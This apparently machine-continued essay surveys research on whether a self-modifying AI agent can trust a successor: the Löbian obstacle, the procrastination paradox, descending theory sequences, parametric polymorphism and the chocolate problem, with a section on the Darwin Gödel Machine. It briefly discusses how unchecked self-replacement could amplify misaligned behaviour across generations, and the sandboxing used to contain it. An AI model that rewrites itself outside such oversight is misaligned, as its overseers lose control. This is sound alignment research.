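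Schmidhuber also suggests that some rewrites should be easy to prove useful, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof search. But a faster search is an improvement only if what the machine will do with its proofs is worth doing sooner, and that depends on whether the proofs are reliable. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version of the rule, under which a rewrite only has to be no worse than carrying on without it. The machine can satisfy this version without assuming soundness if it can prove that every later action will be identical and happen at the same time, but then the successor is no improvement.

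### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, build each changed agent and test it instead of requiring a proof. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial in practice. For example, an extra testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on its language model.

Their system starts from a single coding agent, a Python program wrapped around a language model that stays fixed. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The selected agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

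After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing software projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score went from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The system did better than both a version in which the original agent made all the changes and one that kept only the latest working agent.

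The improvements carried over to another model and another test. Zhang and colleagues had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the SWE-bench run. When they swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 percent and the evolved one 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its development. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

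The Löbian obstacle does not arise for this system, because none of its agents has to prove anything about another. But an agent's score rests on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks, so it gives no assurance about other situations, where two agents with the same score might behave very differently. The line that led to the best agent also included agents, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. This is a sensible way to search for good designs, but it would be reckless for an agent in charge of something dangerous to replace itself this way.

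Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the process could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next. In effect, they provided the harmless default by running all the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and giving them no power to change the archive or the way the system selected parents.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method between proof and plain testing, which limits the probability that a system will ever adopt a change that is no improvement. The user sets a total, say 5 percent, and each test uses up part of it. In one scheme, the first test may err with probability 2.5 percent, the second with about 0.8 percent, and so on, with the total never exceeding 5 percent. Without such a limit, errors accumulate. In one of the paper's simulations, the system adopted every change that looked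 better on eight sample tasks. In 76.5 percent of the 2,000 runs, it adopted at least one change that was no improvement within 40 rounds.

This is a much better guarantee than a benchmark score, but it covers only the average score on tasks drawn from a fixed source, whereas the parent in the register example wanted to know about everything its child would do. Wu and colleagues also exclude changes to the tester, the part of the agent that evaluates changes. The agent may rewrite its model, its training procedure or its task code, but changing the tester requires a separate argument. An agent that rewrites all of itself would have to supply that argument, and would again be assessing an evaluator much like itself.

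### If real agents don't act on proofs

The success of testing raises an objection to the whole model. Agents in use today adopt changes to their code because the changes passed tests or a reviewer approved them, so it is unclear why a limit on proofs should matter to these agents.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff answered that they meant the model to expose a difficulty, not to propose a design for a real machine. MIRI conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best formal model then available of reasoning about a successor in general terms. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* adds that people already use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. An agent might do the same for its riskiest rewrites, even if it reasoned more loosely about everything else.

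This is a reasonable defence of studying the model. The model shows that one natural way to write down "I trust reasoning like mine" fails, though not that every other way must. Anyone who proposes another way should check that it doesn't fail for a similar reason. Fallenstein and Soares think it likely that many of these difficulties have counterparts in systems that don't use proofs. They give one example, a system based on probabilities that runs into a related paradox, which is weak support for such a general expectation. The derivation given here also doesn't cover an agent that is content to be 99.9 percent sure of its successor.

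Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 remark that machines needed human help to prove theorems about large systems also looks dated. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Proofs about large software systems therefore no longer look out of reach.

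Stronger provers do not remove the obstacle, however, because T can prove line 3 for the pair 5 and 5 only if T is inconsistent. They may even make the problem more pressing, since a child that can find 17-million-line proofs is well worth building, and its parent has little hope of anticipating what it will prove.

The Riemann proof is an example of the easy case, because it was finished before anyone relied on it. The Lean community could check every line by computer and did not have to decide whether to believe whatever Claude might prove next.

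## Why an axiom of self-trust fails: the procrastination paradox

The parent agent lacks a single premise, that whatever its theory T proves is true. The obvious remedy is to add this premise to T. For every property φ that T can express, the new axiom is:

for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n).

The self-trust axiom resembles the layers of soundness that allow an agent seven rewrites, but each layer covers only proofs in the theory below it. The axiom has to cover every proof in T, including proofs that use the axiom itself, because a successor that also reasons in T will use it too.

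### An axiom about its own theory

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the diagonal lemma makes it possible for an axiom to mention the theory it belongs to, despite the apparent circularity. The lemma generalizes the construction behind the sentence L and allows a formula to refer to its own code number. One can therefore write a formula that describes the axioms of T as those of ZFC plus, for each φ, a self-trust axiom about the theory this same formula describes.

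The resulting theory is inconsistent. T proves □φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ. In the register example, an agent that reasons in T could prove that 5 and 5 add up to 8 and multiply to 12, write them, and lose $1,000. It might find such a proof quickly, since the proof of Löb's theorem takes only a dozen lines.

The axiom also leads to bad decisions through reasoning that sounds ordinary. This matters because a defender of the axiom might reply that the contradiction depends on an odd sentence like L, which an agent working with registers has no reason to construct.

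### The button

Yudkowsky wrote about such a case in "The Procrastination Paradox", one of the short workshop reports listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants someone to press a button at some time, and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

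The agent considers what will happen if it does nothing now. At the next step, it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed eventually even if it waits again. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it sees no harm in waiting. It repeats this reasoning at every step, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

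The agent's argument does not mention code numbers or formal proofs. It needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning.

The procrastination paradox differs from a similar puzzle in which pressing the button at step t pays t dollars. In that puzzle, waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever pays nothing. The problem is that the goal has no best outcome. In the procrastination paradox, pressing the button immediately achieves the best outcome, and the agent fails because of what it believes about its successor.

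### The formal version

Fallenstein and Soares formalise the story with their suggester-verifier design, in which the agent departs from a fallback action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. There are two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting, and the fallback is to press. Let v(1) and v(0) be the expected utilities of the two actions, and let a* be the action that this design selects. Then:

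v(1) = 1 and v(0) = v(a*).

The second equation holds because waiting leaves a successor of the same design facing the same choice, so waiting is worth whatever the successor's action is worth. The agent can wait only if T proves P, the statement that v(0) ≥ v(1). With the self-trust axiom, T proves P as follows.

1. Either a* is 1, or a* is 0 and T proves P. The agent can read this from the code.
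2. If a* is 1, then v(0) = v(1), so P is true.
3. If a* is 0, then T proves P, so by the self-trust axiom P is true.
4. Either way, P is true.

The suggester submits this proof, the verifier accepts it, and the agent waits, as does every later version.

The proof fails at line 3. If a* is 0, the second equation reduces to v(0) = v(0), which is true whatever waiting is worth. The conclusion that waiting is as good as pressing comes entirely from applying the axiom to a proof the successor is supposed to have, which is this same proof. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the fault as an induction with no base case. Each version's claim depends on the next version's, and no version ever establishes the claim by pressing the button.

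In the story, a button that nobody ever presses is worth 0, but the equations alone don't imply this. If we add this fact to T, T becomes inconsistent. T proves P, but it also proves that the agent will find the proof of P and wait at every step, so it proves that v(0) is 0 and P is false.

### A different theory at every step

One might hope to avoid the contradiction by giving each version of the agent its own theory. Version n reasons in T<sub>n</sub>, which contains the axiom that everything T<sub>n+1</sub> proves is true, so no theory has an axiom about itself. Suppose version n waits if T<sub>n</sub> proves that some later version will press the button, and otherwise presses it.

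T<sub>n</sub> can then prove that some version later than n presses the button, which is what version n must prove in order to wait. If version n + 1 presses the button, the claim holds immediately. If version n + 1 waits, then T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that some version after n + 1 will press, and by the axiom this is true.

The argument works for every n, so every version waits, and what each one proved is false. Therefore, if a program generates an infinite sequence of such theories and each theory fully trusts the next, the sequence cannot be sound.

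The theories may still be consistent. T<sub>n</sub> proves that some later version will press the button, and it can also prove that any particular later version will wait. But contradicting the first claim would take infinitely many of these proofs, one for each later version. The agent is like one that accepts the axiom "PA is inconsistent" and waits forever for a program to halt. A repair of the Löbian obstacle therefore has to do more than avoid contradiction.

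### Why an agent that uses ZFC presses the button

If T is plain ZFC, line 3 is not available. The suggester finds no proof that waiting is good enough, so the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button rather than putting it off forever. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The same obstacle prevents an agent from approving harmless rewrites.

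The statement P shows the same trade-off. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the suggester finds a proof of P whenever one exists, and that a button nobody presses is worth 0. If ZFC proves P, every version of the agent waits, so P is false. If ZFC does not prove P, the agent is designed to press, and a successor would press too, so waiting one step would do no harm and P is true. P is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability, like the sentence in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and a consistent ZFC cannot prove it. The agent could safely have waited one step, but only because it cannot prove this.

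A real suggester has limited time. ZFC can then prove P after all, by an exhaustive check that no proof within the limit proves P. But that proof is too long for the suggester to find, so the agent still presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back. It has to let an agent install an equal successor when this is harmless, without letting a line of successors pass the task on forever. This is difficult because any single delay is harmless if the next version presses the button. An agent that approves each step only because the next version will follow the same standards cannot tell a short delay from an endless one.

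The narrow sense of "safe" does not rule out endless delay either, since an agent may rewrite itself forever and never fill the registers. The button example shows this failure because its fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1. The verifier is supposed to guarantee a result at least that good, but the agent gets 0.

### Deadlines and discounting

The story assumes that time never runs out and that the agent does not care how long it waits. If either assumption changes, the conclusion no longer follows.

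With a deadline, the induction has a base case. If only presses up to step 100 count, then waiting at step 100 is worth 0, so the version at step 100 presses the button if no earlier one has. The version at step 99 can then wait safely, and so can the ones before it. The commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* makes the general point that some agent will press the button if the chain of successors must end, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a limit.

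A deadline also suits the descending layers of soundness, because the layers can run out when the task ends. A version with seven steps left can use T<sub>7</sub>, the next can use T<sub>6</sub>, and so on until the last version, which presses the button without having to trust a successor. But many tasks have no natural last step, and a designer who invents one has to guess how long the work will take. An agent indifferent to time may also wait until the last step, when a small fault would be enough to make the task fail.

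Discounting makes later rewards worth less. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.9. The second equation then becomes:

v(0) = 0.9 × v(a*).

If the successor presses, waiting is worth 0.9. If the successor waits, v(0) = 0.9 × v(0), and the only solution is 0. Discounting therefore fixes the value that the original equations left undetermined. Waiting is worse than pressing in both cases, so an agent with a sound theory presses at once.

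Discounting still permits a useful delay. Suppose an agent could improve itself first, and a press by an improved version would be worth up to 2 before discounting. After six steps the discounted value is at most 2 × 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.06, which may still justify the wait. After seven it is at most about 0.96, less than the value of pressing at the start. The discount acts as a soft deadline, as would a small risk at every step, such as a 10 percent chance that the button breaks.

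According to the post, one could probably prove that agents behave optimally if sufficiently late actions can have only a small effect on utility, a restriction that Benja Fallenstein had suggested. The post expresses less confidence that we should want this restriction. It raises the question of whether a wonderful civilisation that died out after some length of time could be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Anyone who answers no cannot accept the restriction without changing what the agent is meant to value.

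Neither a deadline nor discounting fixes the self-trust axiom. T is still inconsistent, so it also proves that 0.9 is at least 1 and that missing the deadline does no harm. Deadlines and discounting block the natural argument for waiting, but an agent that uses T can still prove that waiting is best. They are more useful with a weaker form of trust, and discounting is part of one of the repairs that Fallenstein and Soares consider.

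The agent in the procrastination paradox goes wrong at the first step, so the paradox is a concern even though no machine will ever complete an infinite series of delays. After a million steps, the button would still be unpressed, and the agent would have a proof, valid by its own standards, in favour of every delay. This is relevant to an objection from another commenter on the post, who doubted that an agent could keep putting off a task forever in real life, and found it hard to demand correct answers to infinite problems when so many systems of reasoning fail on them.

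### The paradox with probabilities

Replacing proof with probability does not automatically avoid the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox arises "in almost the same form" in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to try to get around the Löbian obstacle.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives a version of the paradox for reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's system. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when the program consults the oracle. In this version, each agent in an endless line asks the oracle whether a later agent will press the button. If the probability is less than 1, the agent must press it. Otherwise, the agent may press it or not.

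Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses were less than 1. The probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses could be no higher, so it would also be less than 1. But then agent 5 would have to press, making the first probability 1, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so the oracle has to assign probability 1 to a press by some later agent. No agent is then required to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if none ever does.

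## Ways to trust a successor by proof

A parent agent can approve a child that reasons as it does only if it uses a weaker version of the self-trust axiom or a test that requires no such axiom. Researchers have tried both approaches, and their proposals can be compared using Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements: indefinite tiling, coherent quantified belief, reflective trust and naturalistic trust.

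### An endless sequence of theories

An agent with seven layers of soundness can rewrite itself only seven times, because each successor's theory has one layer fewer. Marcello Herreshoff's repair, which he and Yudkowsky published in 2013, instead uses an infinite sequence of theories. The parent reasons in T<sub>0</sub>, its child in T<sub>1</sub>, its grandchild in T<sub>2</sub>, and so on.

The button example showed that such a sequence cannot be sound if each theory fully trusts the next. If each T<sub>n</sub> consisted only of PA and the soundness schema for T<sub>n+1</sub>, all the theories would even be inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that every theory in the sequence proves 0 = 1.

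1. Suppose PA proves P. Then T<sub>n</sub> can verify this. Since T<sub>n+1</sub> contains PA, T<sub>n</sub> can also verify that T<sub>n+1</sub> proves P.
2. T<sub>n</sub> has the soundness schema for T<sub>n+1</sub>, so it proves P. According to P, T<sub>n+1</sub> proves 0 = 1, so by the schema again, T<sub>n</sub> proves 0 = 1.
3. This holds for every n. So if PA proves P, then P is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it then proves P.

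Herreshoff blocked the argument by adding a condition. His T<sub>n</sub> consists of PA and, for every property φ, the axiom:

if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every number m, if T<sub>n+1</sub> proves φ(m), then φ(m).

For any particular n, this works as well as the plain schema. T<sub>n</sub> can check by calculation that n does not code a contradiction in ZF, and the parent can then approve its child. But PA cannot prove that every number passes the check, because that would prove ZF consistent. So PA cannot show in general that each theory has the schema for the next, and step 2 fails.

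However, the argument does work if we replace 0 = 1 with "ZF is inconsistent" throughout. If n fails the check, ZF is inconsistent, which is the conclusion we need. If n passes, step 2 works as before. So every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent, a claim hardly any mathematician believes.

The definition also looks circular, since T<sub>0</sub> is defined in terms of T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>1</sub> in terms of T<sub>2</sub>, and so on. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

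The theories prove a false theorem, but they are consistent if ZF is. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives a variation of the proof, which for Herreshoff's theories goes like this. Reasoning in ZF, we assume that ZF is inconsistent. Then some smallest n codes a contradiction. The condition fails at that n, so T<sub>n</sub> adds nothing to PA. T<sub>n−1</sub> adds one layer of soundness, T<sub>n−2</sub> adds two, and T<sub>0</sub> adds n. ZF proves all these layered theories consistent. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T<sub>0</sub> is consistent.

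Suppose that T<sub>0</sub> were inconsistent. ZF would prove this, and from it would prove that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T<sub>0</sub> is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, and if T<sub>n+1</sub> were inconsistent, T<sub>n</sub> would prove that as well.

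A consistent theory that contains PA may prove some false theorems, but none of the form "for every n, a checkable property holds", because PA would prove that the property fails for the counterexample, and the theory would then be inconsistent. An agent in this sequence would therefore never write 5 and 5 in the registers. Its false theorems are claims that something will eventually happen, such as that a search for contradictions in ZF will succeed, and it is open to the procrastination paradox.

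Every repair of the same kind has this drawback. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a construction by the logician Albert Visser that works almost exactly like Herreshoff's, and whose theories also prove false claims that something exists. The paper also cites a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh about statements of the form "there is an x such that for every y, a checkable property holds", such as "from some day on, the machine never fails again". No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong theories in which every theory is correct about such statements and proves that the next one is too. Full trust includes trust in these statements, so in any such repair some of the theories must prove something false.

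### Trusting less and proving nothing false

Since Herreshoff's theories are reliable about statements of the form "for every n, a checkable property holds", an agent could limit its trust to those. Fallenstein and Paul Christiano did this at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. In their sequence, T<sub>n</sub> adds a single axiom to PA:

if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent.

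The proof just given also shows that these theories are consistent, with "T is consistent" in place of each layer of soundness. This time the theories are also sound, because the axiom of T<sub>n</sub> is only that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent, which is true.

Trust in the child's consistency is enough for many purposes. Suppose T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that a reactor will never overheat, but the reactor will overheat at step 500. If a calculation can show what happens by step 500, then PA proves that the reactor overheats. T<sub>n+1</sub> proves this too, so it is inconsistent. The same argument works for any step and can be carried out in T<sub>n</sub>, so T<sub>n</sub> can prove from the consistency of T<sub>n+1</sub> that the reactor will never overheat.

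Each theory is slightly weaker than the one before, because T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent and T<sub>n+1</sub> does not prove this itself. But the loss does not accumulate as it does with layers of soundness. Logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, and a sequence of ordinals can decrease only finitely many times. Fallenstein therefore argues that from some point on, all the theories have the same strength by this measure, and conjectures that they all have the same strength as PA.

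Many goals involve more than avoiding disaster. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to discounted utility, where the agent must show that one endless stream of rewards is worth at least as much as another. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and each step's weight is 0.9 times the last, starting from 1, the rewards after the first 100 steps are together worth less than 0.0003. The agent can therefore cut both streams off and add to the proposed action's total the most that its remaining rewards could be worth. The action is at least as good as the fallback exactly if it comes out at least as good at every pair of cut-off points. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions, each comparison is a finite calculation, so the claim has the form that the theories can trust.

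The button claim does not fit this form, because "somebody presses it at some time" asserts that a step exists. Trust can still extend to such claims. According to Łełyk and Walsh, a program can list a sequence of theories, each of which is right about every statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable property holds" and proves that the next theory is too. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is one such statement, and the button claim is a simpler case, as long as a calculation can check whether a given version presses. An agent with such a theory would delay only if it had a proof that somebody will press the button, and somebody would, because the theory is right about such claims.

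The condition that each theory checks case by case is also there because of a result by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. They showed that if PA could prove in general that each theory in such a sequence proves the next one consistent, the theories could not all be consistent. An agent can therefore approve its child, and the child can approve its own child, but the agent cannot prove this way that the approvals will continue forever.

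All these sequences allow indefinite tiling, but each version can trust only the theories used by later versions. Version 8 cannot rely on a conclusion that version 7 left in a note if version 7 proved it in T<sub>7</sub>. Version 7 could instead prove the conclusion in T<sub>1,000</sub>, which every version up to 999 trusts, but versions from 1,000 onward could not rely on the note. Two identical computers that both use T<sub>7</sub> cannot learn from each other's results without checking the proofs, so these repairs meet the requirement of naturalistic trust only for machines further down the sequence.

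### An unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* allows parent and child to use the same theory. The theory, K, adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some number that no axiom specifies. For every property φ, K has the axiom:

if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Suppose the parent looks after the reactor and takes an action only if K proves that the reactor will then be safe for the next κ steps. To build a child that follows the same rule, the parent must prove this about building it. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the parent can argue that the child will act only if K proves that the reactor will be safe for κ steps from then on. By the axiom, the reactor will be safe for κ − 1 steps from then on. If the step in which the parent builds the child is also safe, the reactor will be safe for κ steps from now.

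K is sound whichever number κ stands for, by induction:

- Let κ be 0. The new axioms apply only if κ > 0, so they are all true, and so is everything K proves.
- Suppose everything K proves is true when κ is k. Now let κ be k + 1. The axiom then says that if K proves φ(κ), φ(k) is true, which is what we supposed. So the axioms are true when κ is k + 1, and so is everything K proves.

Löb's theorem does not make K inconsistent, because K cannot prove κ > 0. Everything K proves is true when κ is 0. If φ is 0 = 1, which doesn't mention κ, the axiom implies that K is consistent if κ > 0. A designer might reasonably add κ > 0 as an axiom, since the agent will run for more than zero steps, but K would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

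In a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Soares explains that such an agent thinks its reasoning might be inconsistent after step κ, but doesn't mind because its goal doesn't cover what happens after that. The designer can conclude more than the agent, because a theorem of K holds for every value of κ. If K proves that the agent is safe for κ steps, the designer can conclude that it is safe for a million steps, or for a billion.

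The main drawback is that goals must be divided into slices of time. To justify waiting, the agent at the button would have to prove that somebody will then press it within κ steps. This is false when κ is 1, because waiting uses up the only step, so K does not prove it. This prevents the procrastination paradox, but it also prevents the agent from delaying the press by one step when that would be harmless. Soares mentions a stronger version by Fallenstein that can express goals such as doing something eventually, with time to think before choosing a deadline. Some goals are still hard to express in it, for reasons related to the paradox.

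The post let κ stand for an ordinal so that an agent could prove that its line of successors is infinite, but its author later withdrew the proof. The argument replaces κ with κ − 1, which fails for an ordinal such as ω because no number comes immediately before it.

An agent that uses K can make limited use of its old notes. If a note records a proof in K that a valve is safe, the agent can conclude that the valve is safe if κ > 0, which is enough for a goal that only has to be met when κ > 0. If the agent writes this conclusion down and relies on the new note the next day, it can conclude only that the valve is safe if κ > 1. Each link in a chain of notes raises the bound on κ by one, and so does relying on a result from another computer.

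One of the papers reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) implemented a later form of this idea, called model polymorphism, in working software. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a principle for trusting proofs in HOL, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. In a passage that MIRI quotes in its response, the external reviewer objected that the paper discussed no case study.

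### Provable, assertible, true

None of these repairs meets the requirement of coherent quantified belief for the agent's own theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. Let T be such a theory, and let C(g) be the statement that g is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can prove that, for every g, C(g) is provable in T. If g is not such a proof, a calculation confirms it, and if g is such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything. The requirement would then oblige T to prove "C(g) for every g", which states that T is consistent and which a consistent T cannot prove.

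The descending sequences meet a weaker version. If T<sub>n</sub> in Herreshoff's sequence proves that, for every m, T<sub>n+1</sub> proves φ(m), then T<sub>n</sub> also proves that φ(m) holds for every m.

Weaver's own solution is to change what the agent needs to know before it acts. He adds to arithmetic a predicate "assertible", meaning roughly that a statement has a perfect rational justification. His axioms include the following:

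- If φ, then φ is assertible.
- If φ → ψ is assertible and φ is assertible, then ψ is assertible.
- "φ(n) for every n" is assertible exactly if φ(n) is assertible for every n.

He omits the inference from "φ is assertible" to φ. That inference would validate every justification at once, including those that depend on it. He also does not assume that statements containing the new predicate are either true or false.

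The resulting theory proves, by induction over the lines of a proof, that everything it proves is assertible, since its axioms are assertible and each step preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem would apply if the theory could also conclude that everything it proves is true, but it lacks the step from "assertible" to "true". As long as the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves a false arithmetical statement, or that such a statement is assertible, assertibly assertible, and so on.

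Weaver adds a rule of action, the box rule, to make this useful. If knowing φ would permit the agent to take an action, then knowing that φ is assertible also permits that action. The agent that finds its note about the valve can now open it, because it knows that a proof of the valve's safety exists and therefore that the valve's safety is assertible. The agent can also act on another computer's result, and on "φ(n) for every n" when it knows that it could prove each case.

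Building a child that acts for itself is harder, because the parent has to approve all the child's actions in advance. Weaver gives each agent a different standard. Agent 1 has to prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ<sub>1</sub> times over (assertibly assertible, and so on). Agent 2 has to prove the same for κ<sub>2</sub> times, where κ<sub>1</sub> = κ<sub>2</sub> + 1, and the number keeps dropping by one with each later agent, without end. When agent 2 acts, there is a proof that the goal is assertible κ<sub>2</sub> times over, so this fact is itself assertible, which adds the one level that agent 1 needs.

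No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, since each would have to be smaller than the one before. The theory is still consistent, because a contradiction could use only finitely many of the equations, and a large enough κ<sub>1</sub> makes it possible to satisfy those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ<sub>1</sub> as a very large unspecified number and admits that the system is "nonstandard". The agents' standards also no longer obey the box rule as he states it.

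A more serious problem is that the argument for approving a child works for any goal, including "somebody presses the button". Since the countdown never reaches a last agent, the procrastination paradox returns. Weaver also suggests a more cautious arrangement in which the child may prove theorems but not act. This avoids the problem but removes much of the reason for building a successor.

Dan Willard's self-verifying theories weaken arithmetic until Gödel's theorem no longer applies. Some can prove their own consistency because they lack some of PA's assumptions, such as that any two numbers have a product. Some can still prove suitable translations of all PA's theorems of the form "for every n, a checkable property holds". But a theory that cannot prove that products always exist is poorly suited to reasoning about programs, which can easily compute very large numbers. Consistency is also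 only one instance of the soundness schema, and the argument that extends it to other instances uses some of the arithmetic that these theories lack.

### The chocolate problem

An agent could also keep PA as it is and prove something different about its successor. Vladimir Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) contains a small problem that is convenient for comparing such proposals. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's source code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program to say yes to chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors. But every successor it accepts must also say yes to chocolate, and so must every successor that those accept, and so on. A program counts as good if it and all these descendants say yes to chocolate. To set aside limits on computing time, the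 program can consult an oracle that determines whether PA proves a given statement.

Refusing every successor is safe but pointless. Accepting only exact copies is hardly better, since it rules out a program that differs by a single space. A natural program, Bot, accepts chocolate, and accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y is good. If PA is sound, Bot is good.

Bot does not accept itself, however. PA would have to prove that Bot is good, and therefore that everything Bot accepts is good:

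for every program Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

Let Y be a program that rejects chocolate. PA refutes good(Y), so for this Y the implication holds only if PA does not prove good(Y), and so only if PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the implication for this Y.

Weaver had considered accepting weaker evidence, by letting an agent act on φ if it can prove φ, □φ, □□φ, or any deeper nesting. He rejected this because the agent might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove φ, □φ, or any deeper nesting. The idea fails outright for Bot. If Bot is good, PA is consistent, so a proof of □…□good(Bot) would yield a proof of □…□(PA is consistent). Because PA can prove Gödel's second theorem about itself, this would in turn yield a proof of □…□(0 = 1), which is false if PA is sound.

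Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, changes the definition of good instead. Call the new property good*:

X is good* if X says yes to chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □good*(Y).

good* appears on both sides of the definition, but on the right only inside a provability box, so the diagonal lemma gives a formula that satisfies it. A commenter on the post pointed out that all such formulas are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem, so the programmer can pick any of them.

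The new program, Bot*, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good*. PA can then prove that Bot* is good*:

1. Bot* says yes to chocolate, by its code.
2. Bot* accepts Y exactly if □good*(Y), also by its code.
3. For Bot*, the second half of the definition therefore becomes: for every Y, if □good*(Y), then □good*(Y). This is true by logic alone.

So Bot* accepts itself. It also accepts the original Bot, and everything that Bot accepts.

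The parent in the register example could not infer "the pair is right" from "a proof exists". Payor's definition does not require that inference. Bot* proves only that each successor will come with a proof that the successor is good*, not that it will say yes to chocolate.

If PA is sound, a successor that is provably good* says yes to chocolate, and so does each of its own successors, by the same argument. The designer only has to trust proofs in PA, as anyone willing to run an agent that acts on such proofs already does.

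Payor himself calls the result brittle and says the idea is not new, crediting a comment from 13 years earlier. He gives an example of a reasonable successor that Bot* rejects, a program that accepts Y if PA proves that a proof of good*(Y) exists. If PA is sound, such a proof does exist, so this program accepts exactly what Bot* accepts. But before Bot* could accept it, PA would have to prove:

for every Y, □□good*(Y) → □good*(Y).

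If Y says no to chocolate, this becomes □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this implication only if it also proved □(0 = 1), the statement that PA is inconsistent. So Bot* can trust a successor that searches for proofs exactly as it does, but not one that relies on another machine's report that a proof exists.

### Comparing the successor with the parent

Slepnev's earlier solution has the program compare Y with itself. His naive version accepts Y if PA proves "if I am good, then Y is good". This rule fails because it accepts every Y, including those that say no to chocolate. If PA proves the conditional for some Y, the program accepts that Y. If the program is good, everything it accepts is good, so the conditional is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the conditional for every Y.

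The better version counts how many steps it takes for a program to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. Program X accepts program Y if PA proves, for every n, that if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't either.

If PA is sound, X never loses. It can't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate. So no successor it accepts can lose in one step, which means X can't lose in two, and so on. X also accepts itself, since it can't lose sooner than it does. The argument that broke the naive version fails here because, if X accepts Y and can't lose in n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in n − 1, and Löb's theorem requires the same n on both sides. Parametric polymorphism avoids Löb's theorem through a similar reduction by one.

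Wei Dai suggested a variant in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only programs X would accept. This rule is easier to understand, but under it no descendant can accept a successor that the original program would have rejected. Slepnev found a program that his own rule accepts and Dai's does not. Slepnev's rule still rejects a version of itself that relies on a proof that a proof exists, for the same reason Bot* does.

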